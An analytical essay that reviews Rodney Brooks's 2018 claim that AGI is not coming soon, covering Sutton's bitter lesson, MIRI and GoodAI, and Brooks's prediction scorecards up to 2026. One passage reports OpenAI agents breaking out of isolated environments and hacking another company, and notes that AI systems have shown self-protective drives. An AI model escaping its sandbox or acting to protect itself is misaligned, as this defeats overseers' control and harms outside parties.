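Brooks extended the chemistry comparison in the comments on the April essay, after a reader objected that history is a poor guide to technology. He suggested that deep learning might be like Dmitri Mendeleev's early periodic table of 1869, which probably made people think they were suddenly much closer to making gold. The comparison is a good warning against assuming that one advance is the last one needed. But if deep learning is AI's periodic table, the centuries of alchemy before Mendeleev are a poor guide to the pace of chemistry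 after him.

### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton read the same seventy years quite differently. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that researchers kept trying to build human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first but then held them back, and that the breakthroughs came from general methods, most importantly search and learning, that could use more and more computing power.

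His cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge.

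If Sutton is right, the old forecasts failed largely because computers were too weak and researchers misdirected their effort. The Dartmouth group's belief that machine capacity was not the main obstacle would then be one of the most damaging mistakes in the field. Past failures would also be weak evidence about the future, because researchers had only a tiny fraction of the computing power that came later.

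Brooks replied within a week with *A Better Lesson* (2019), which makes six objections that come down to two complaints. The first is that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. People designed image-recognition networks to spot an object anywhere in the picture, and chose the architecture, training data and labels. The networks performed worse where designers left something out. One network trained for driving mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, which Brooks says no human would do, because people know that stop signs are red.

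His other complaint is about the resources networks required. They needed up to billions of examples where a person might need a handful, only very large companies could pay for the training, and Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the computing power on a chip, was slowing down. A self-driving car used about 2,500 watts for computing, compared with 20 for a human brain.

The point about ingenuity is sound, but Sutton had already conceded part of it by noting that modern vision networks build in convolution and certain invariances. It is also compatible with his main historical claim, which is that the designs that succeeded, though still made by people, were the ones that made good use of more computation. The point about cost is the more serious objection, because Sutton's argument depends on computing power continuing to get cheaper. But that objection is a forecast about chips and budgets,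 and the failures of the 1960s can't show whether it is right.

### Back propagation and steam

Neural networks are the strongest counterexample to arguing from past failure, because researchers made that argument against them and were wrong. In the sequel, Brooks describes how researchers repeatedly abandoned neural networks and returned to them. Minsky abandoned them after his 1954 thesis. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert published an analysis of what a single artificial neuron could not learn, which stopped most work for years. Back propagation revived the field in 1986, most researchers gave up again about a decade later, and a new training method brought it back in 2006.

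Brooks had been one of those who doubted neural networks. In his 1988 column, he presented them as the latest boom after the bust in expert systems, and noted that old-timers who had lived through the first wave seemed "immunized" against the second. For many years that caution looked sensible. But when a reader commenting on the April essay asked whether researchers had wasted decades on methods that could never have worked, Brooks answered, "We all had decided that back propagation was a dead end. We were wrong."

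Brooks took this as a reason for humility about any technique's prospects, good or bad. He said that hand-built grammars might make a comeback in translation, and that the image-recognition networks of 2018 might look quaint in another sixty-two years. But the mistake weakens his main argument more than he acknowledged. The experts drew the natural conclusion from a long record of disappointment and wrote off the technique that would transform their field.

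In the steam-power essay of November 2026, Brooks starts instead from the successes of neural networks and reinforcement learning, and asks how long the run can last. Steam had a similar run, beginning in 1712, when engineers first used it at scale to pump water out of coal mines. More than fifty years later, a much more efficient engine let factories move away from rivers. Steamships were crossing oceans at a profit by about 1838, and the steam turbine of 1884 made it possible to generate electricity in one place and use it in another. The run ended around 1900. Steam cars lost to petrol cars, and steam was no use for aeroplanes or rockets, although turbines still generate much of the world's electricity.

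Brooks argues that machine learning may reach a problem it can't solve, as steam did, and that researchers should start on its successors now because new technologies take decades to become practical. This advice is sensible, and much easier to defend than the prediction that human-level AI is hundreds of years away. It is also compatible with human-level AI arriving soon, since steam had transformed the world several times before it reached its limits. Brooks writes "We do not know" about both when current methods will reach theirs and how far they will get first.

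## The attack on the label AGI and the forecast "not any time soon"

In April 2018 Brooks was much surer than in the steam essay, and he told journalists flatly that AGI "isn't coming any time soon". His evidence was the field's long history and a review of the groups that used the name AGI.

Several groups with little in common used the label AGI, and Brooks thought reporters had mistaken them for a new push towards human-level AI. He cites no article that makes this mistake, so it is hard to tell how common it was. How long people have had the goal doesn't show how close they are to it, so his case depends on what he found when he looked at the groups.

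### What Brooks counted

The AGI journal had published 47 papers in 14 issues since 2009, with many issues containing a single paper. The computer vision journal that Brooks co-founded had published 2,080. Some of the 47 made predictions about AGI. Most dealt with specific problems in logic or with designs for how a program chooses its next action, and none described a working system that showed intelligence in any meaningful way. The annual AGI conference, which began in 2008, took about twenty papers a year, and Brooks found nothing in them close to engineering.

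He then turned to an "East San Francisco Bay Research Institute" that worked on the mathematics of making AGI safe. Its website listed 93 items since 2001: 10 journal papers, 29 conference presentations, 9 book chapters and 45 internal reports. That was about what he would expect from one middling professor with students. He set aside 36 of them, including all ten journal papers, as mere predictions of when AGI would arrive. The other 57 were theoretical, and he said nobody had used them in an application or demonstration.

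Brooks's last example was an Eastern European company, funded by one entrepreneur, that promised AGI within ten years. It planned to build a single "universal algorithm" that would learn every ability it needed from its surroundings and a teacher. Brooks replied, "Yeah, well, that is just what Turing suggested in 1948", and added that Turing at least had a few ideas about how to do it.

Brooks names neither organisation. The institute is almost certainly the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, whose website described its work as "foundational mathematical research" on smarter-than-human AI. The company is GoodAI, in Prague. This identification is more certain because the sentence Brooks quotes from the company appears word for word in a December 2015 blog post by its founder, Rosa (2015).

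Marek Rosa made his money from video games. According to Radio Prague's *GoodAI's Marek Rosa Part 1*, he put $10 million into GoodAI and hoped to reach its goals in as little as ten years. Synced's *GoodAI* (2017) reported that the company's team of twenty researchers placed themselves between the first two stages of a five-stage plan ending in superhuman AI.

Brooks got one detail wrong. He thought GoodAI had distilled its aspiration from outsiders' proposals, but Rosa described the company's own analysis of what a program would need to get through some simple games. Brooks was right to doubt the timetable, though. GoodAI had not built AGI by July 2025, ten years after its founding.

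Some people did hold the optimistic views he was attacking. A few months after the essay, the companies GoodAI and SingularityNET polled participants at a conference on human-level AI in Prague. Future Timeline's *Human-level artificial intelligence could be achieved "within five to ten years"* (2018) reported that nearly 40% expected AGI in five to ten years and another 28% within two decades. Only 2% thought it would never come. Such a conference attracts people who expect human-level AI, so the poll is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general thought.

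In interviews collected in the World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018), SingularityNET's chief executive, Ben Goertzel, predicted human-level AI in less than ten years. He thought the core algorithms already existed and only needed connecting in different ways. Rosa no longer offered a date but was confident it could happen "any day".

### Checking the institute's papers

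MIRI's current publication list contains ten journal articles from before April 2018, which matches Brooks's count, but his description of them is wrong. Only one is mainly about predictions, and it examines famous forecasts by other people and what they got wrong. A second is about how much we can infer from evolution about how hard AI is to build, which is relevant to when AI might arrive but isn't a forecast. The rest cover subjects such as the dangers of a race between AI developers, the advantages a digital mind might have, and possible responses to catastrophic risk. One is about selecting human embryos for intelligence and isn't about AI.

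Another of the ten, *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014), proposed a new science of safety engineering. It challenged researchers to build systems whose human-friendly values would provably survive repeated self-improvement. This research proposal would make sense whether AGI was ten years away or two hundred.

The figure of 36 predictions also looks much too high. The list has roughly a hundred entries for the period, and on a generous reading about a dozen titles concern when AGI might come or how fast it might develop. Brooks may have counted any paper that discussed a future AGI as a prediction of one. That would explain both errors, but by that standard most research on preventing future accidents would count as forecasting.

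Brooks was also unfair about readership when he wrote that only the journal papers on MIRI's list had a chance of reaching more than a handful of people. AI researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences, and Brooks's own *Intelligence Without Reason* was a conference paper. MIRI's list has several papers from major AI conferences, including one on how to interrupt a learning system safely.

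### Whether applications are a fair test

Brooks was right that MIRI was not a major source of progress towards AGI. But MIRI was trying to make AGI safe, and theory about machines that do not exist yet will have few applications. The same excuse could be made for any useless theory, however, so we also need to ask whether the early safety researchers foresaw problems that later turned up, and whether they found solutions.

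Muehlhauser tried the first test in 2026, after OpenAI agents had broken out of their isolated environments and hacked into another company. He asked Anthropic's Claude models to judge, with hindsight, four early discussions of AI risk. They included a chapter that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky drafted in 2006 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Muehlhauser summarized the verdicts on these two as mostly right about the shape of the problem and mostly wrong about the shape of the technology. A 2008 paper argued that AI systems with very different goals would develop some of the same drives, such as protecting themselves. Claude judged that some of these drives had since appeared, in systems unlike those the paper described.

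This is weak evidence because Muehlhauser chose the documents, had not vetted the assessments, and had written for MIRI himself. Still, it is enough to show that a warning can be useful long before anyone can build a product from it, which Brooks could not have found by counting applications.

MIRI did worse on solutions, by its own account. In 2024 it announced that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had gone too slowly at MIRI and elsewhere. It now thought this research "extremely unlikely to succeed in time" to prevent a catastrophe, and moved most of its effort to policy. This gives some support to Brooks's low opinion of MIRI's practical output, though he would reject MIRI's reason, which was that powerful AI was coming too soon.

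### The laboratories Brooks left out

A reader who liked the essay raised the most damaging objection to the audit, pointing out in the comments that mainstream figures also used the term AGI, including Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. OpenAI stated on its website that its mission was "to build safe AGI". It was therefore unclear whom Brooks meant by the AGI community. He answered many other comments but not this one.

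The omission is hard to defend, because the essay mentions the recent success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Brooks's advice to check whether AGI groups were making measurable progress was good. A journalist who followed it in 2018 would have found two well-funded laboratories with working systems, but Brooks applied it to a small journal, a small conference, a mathematics institute and a start-up. He then told journalists who expected engineered systems from the AGI movement that they were "really, really confused".

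Four and a half years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, accepts that such models were the next big thing in AI. He had offered the label AGI as a reason to expect little from a group, and it was a bad guide for that purpose, even if, as he could fairly reply, OpenAI succeeded with methods from mainstream research and the label contributed nothing.

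Another reader had described the situation better, agreeing that most venues with AGI in their name were speculative and that some came close to charlatanism. But this reader also saw "a thin domain of research" with the same ambitions and enough grounding in engineering to produce real technology.

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026), a journalist who once dismissed the AI safety community, recalls a 2015 conference of effective altruists, who try to use their money and careers to do the most good. He found that AI risk dominated the discussion, and he wrote an article for Vox worrying that a speculative technology was distracting the movement from the world's poorest people. He now thinks it "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". At the conference he met Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who became responsible for Claude's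 personality.

Matthews had reasoned that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be reacting. Brooks relied on a similar assumption when he warned journalists against romanticising outsiders "who don't have academic appointments". Matthews is not neutral, since he now works for what used to be Open Philanthropy, and a reunion with the people who succeeded is weak evidence about those who didn't. He acknowledges that an earlier group of futurists, the Extropians, had a poor record. He still doubts many of the community's wilder forecasts, but he no longer dismisses them without considering them.

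### "Deep learning"

Brooks had the same complaint about "deep learning", where "deep" refers only to the number of layers. Each layer works on the output of the one before it. In image recognition, early layers can pick out edges, and later ones can combine these into shapes and objects. Brooks wrote that the "revolutionary new networks" had the same structure as those of the 1980s, but with "as many as 12" layers.

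The first reader to comment pointed out that some networks had more than 1,000 layers and that researchers no longer trained them in the stages Brooks had described. Brooks replied "Yikes" and thanked the reader for the update. These networks also had a new structure, with shortcuts that let a signal skip a layer and rejoin the main path further on. This keeps the error correction from fading before it reaches the early layers. In the January 2026 scorecard, Brooks dates the figure of "around 12 layers" to 2012 and notes that language models have many more.

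So Brooks was about six years behind on the technology. The mistake matters a little more than a six-year lag might seem to, because a reader of the essay would have thought that neural networks had barely changed since the 1980s except in size. Brooks went on to say that the learning is shallow, but that doesn't follow from the fact that "deep" doesn't mean deep understanding, since we have to learn what a network can do from experiments rather than from its name.

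### When the ten years are up

The ten years that Brooks gave journalists end on 26 April 2028, so in December 2026 the forecast has almost seventeen months left. He defined AGI only as what "the press means", and whether the forecast is likely to be judged right depends heavily on the definition.

If AGI means a machine that can do the intellectual work people do, recent evidence counts against the forecast. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the result also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into Rust in 11 days. Anthropic estimated in September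 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

People still supervised that research and led most of it, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. So machines do not yet cover the full range of intellectual work, but they do some of the hardest parts, and "not any time soon" describes that poorly.

In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (May 2025), Brooks says that hype about generative AI confuses performance with competence. When a person does something difficult, we can usually guess what else that person can do, but the same guess often fails with a machine. For example, when Brooks first used ChatGPT, he asked it how to adapt a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, to Apple's new chips. It gave detailed instructions that used functions with plausible names,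 but the functions did not exist.

The distinction is a good reason not to trust a model with an unfamiliar job just because it has done another one well. It matters less when judging a finished result. A computer has checked the proof of the local smoothing conjecture, and the proof's validity doesn't depend on what the model understood. By January 2026 Brooks himself saw "real progress" in coding assistants, though he called programming a narrow use.

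If AGI must also have the physical competence of an ordinary person, Brooks will almost certainly be right in 2028. In July, Brooks (2026) reported in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had demonstrated, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around almost any American home with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. The "homes" in promotional videos were film sets with wide walkways and no people. He has some authority here, since iRobot has put 55 million cleaning robots into real houses. In the January scorecard, he used children's abilities as the standard. A four-year-old can walk into a strange house, climb the stairs and open a door with an unfamiliar handle. A nine-year-old could do most of a delivery driver's job, apart from the heavy parcels.

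However, having a body was not much of a requirement in the history Brooks tells. The Dartmouth proposal was about language, concepts, self-improvement and creativity, and Turing suggested leaving the sensors and motors for later. If we judge the forecast by the founders' ambitions, the mathematics should count for more than the stairs.

The strictest definition requires a machine to match people at everything, and the limits of home robots are enough to show that no machine does so yet. Brooks's predictions from January 2018 suggest he had something even more demanding in mind. He predicted that an AI system with an ongoing existence like a mouse's, in which no day repeats another, would come no earlier than 2030. A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would come no earlier than 2048. A robot that understands its own existence, or that of humans, as a six-year-old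 understands humans would not come before 2050. In setting these dates, Brooks assumed that machines would acquire abilities in roughly the order that animals and children do. Machines in 2026 can prove theorems, but in Brooks's view they still lack the ongoing existence of a mouse.

### How Brooks scored himself

Brooks made those predictions on 1 January 2018, nearly four months before the origins essay, and has reviewed them every year since. The ones most relevant to the essay stood as follows in 2026.

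| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Correct: language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context | Demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | "Too optimistic" |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Demonstration no earlier than 2026 | No demonstration by July |
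| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, called early |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Still open |

In the first row, Brooks got the year right and correctly predicted that the key work was already in print (*Attention Is All You Need* had appeared in 2017). He admits that he had no idea the next big thing would be language models. He had predicted something *beyond* deep learning, and expected the popular press to be running stories by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over. But language models are very large deep networks, as he explains elsewhere in the same scorecard, so the breakthrough came from the technique he thought was nearing its limits.

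In January 2026, Brooks complained that the language models behind conversational agents have no memory beyond the text currently in their context. He thinks they need some way to store their experiences and probably to keep updating themselves.

Most of Brooks's successes are predictions that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction fails only if the thing happens early, so it counts as correct even if the thing never happens. Brooks is open about this format, and he concludes that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic. That conclusion is fair for robots, self-driving cars and space travel, where progress disappointed almost everyone. His record is weaker evidence of his judgement about intellectual work, because the 2018 list contains no prediction about when a machine would prove an important theorem or write a large program.

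### Other forecasts in 2026

At the start of 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another long-standing sceptic, predicted in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He doubted that many people would still publicly disagree, and he cited Brooks on the difficulty of getting robots to work in homes.

By November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, had shortened his forecast. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel hosted, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation.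 He also saw about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029.

Brooks had not changed his position by August. When a reader of his essay on technological time scales suggested that generative AI might be shortening the usual cycles, Brooks told the reader, "You are wrong," calling the suggestion the "this time is different" mistake.

Patel and Erdil are forecasting different things, since a machine could outdo every expert long before it took over every job. Neither date clearly contradicts Brooks's ten-year forecast. Even on Patel's timetable, AI might not match the best experts in every field until after April 2028, and Brooks could then tell the journalists that he had been right. But three months after writing the essay, he suspected that human-level AI would take hundreds of years, and 2030 is only twelve years after the essay and 2040 only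 twenty-two.
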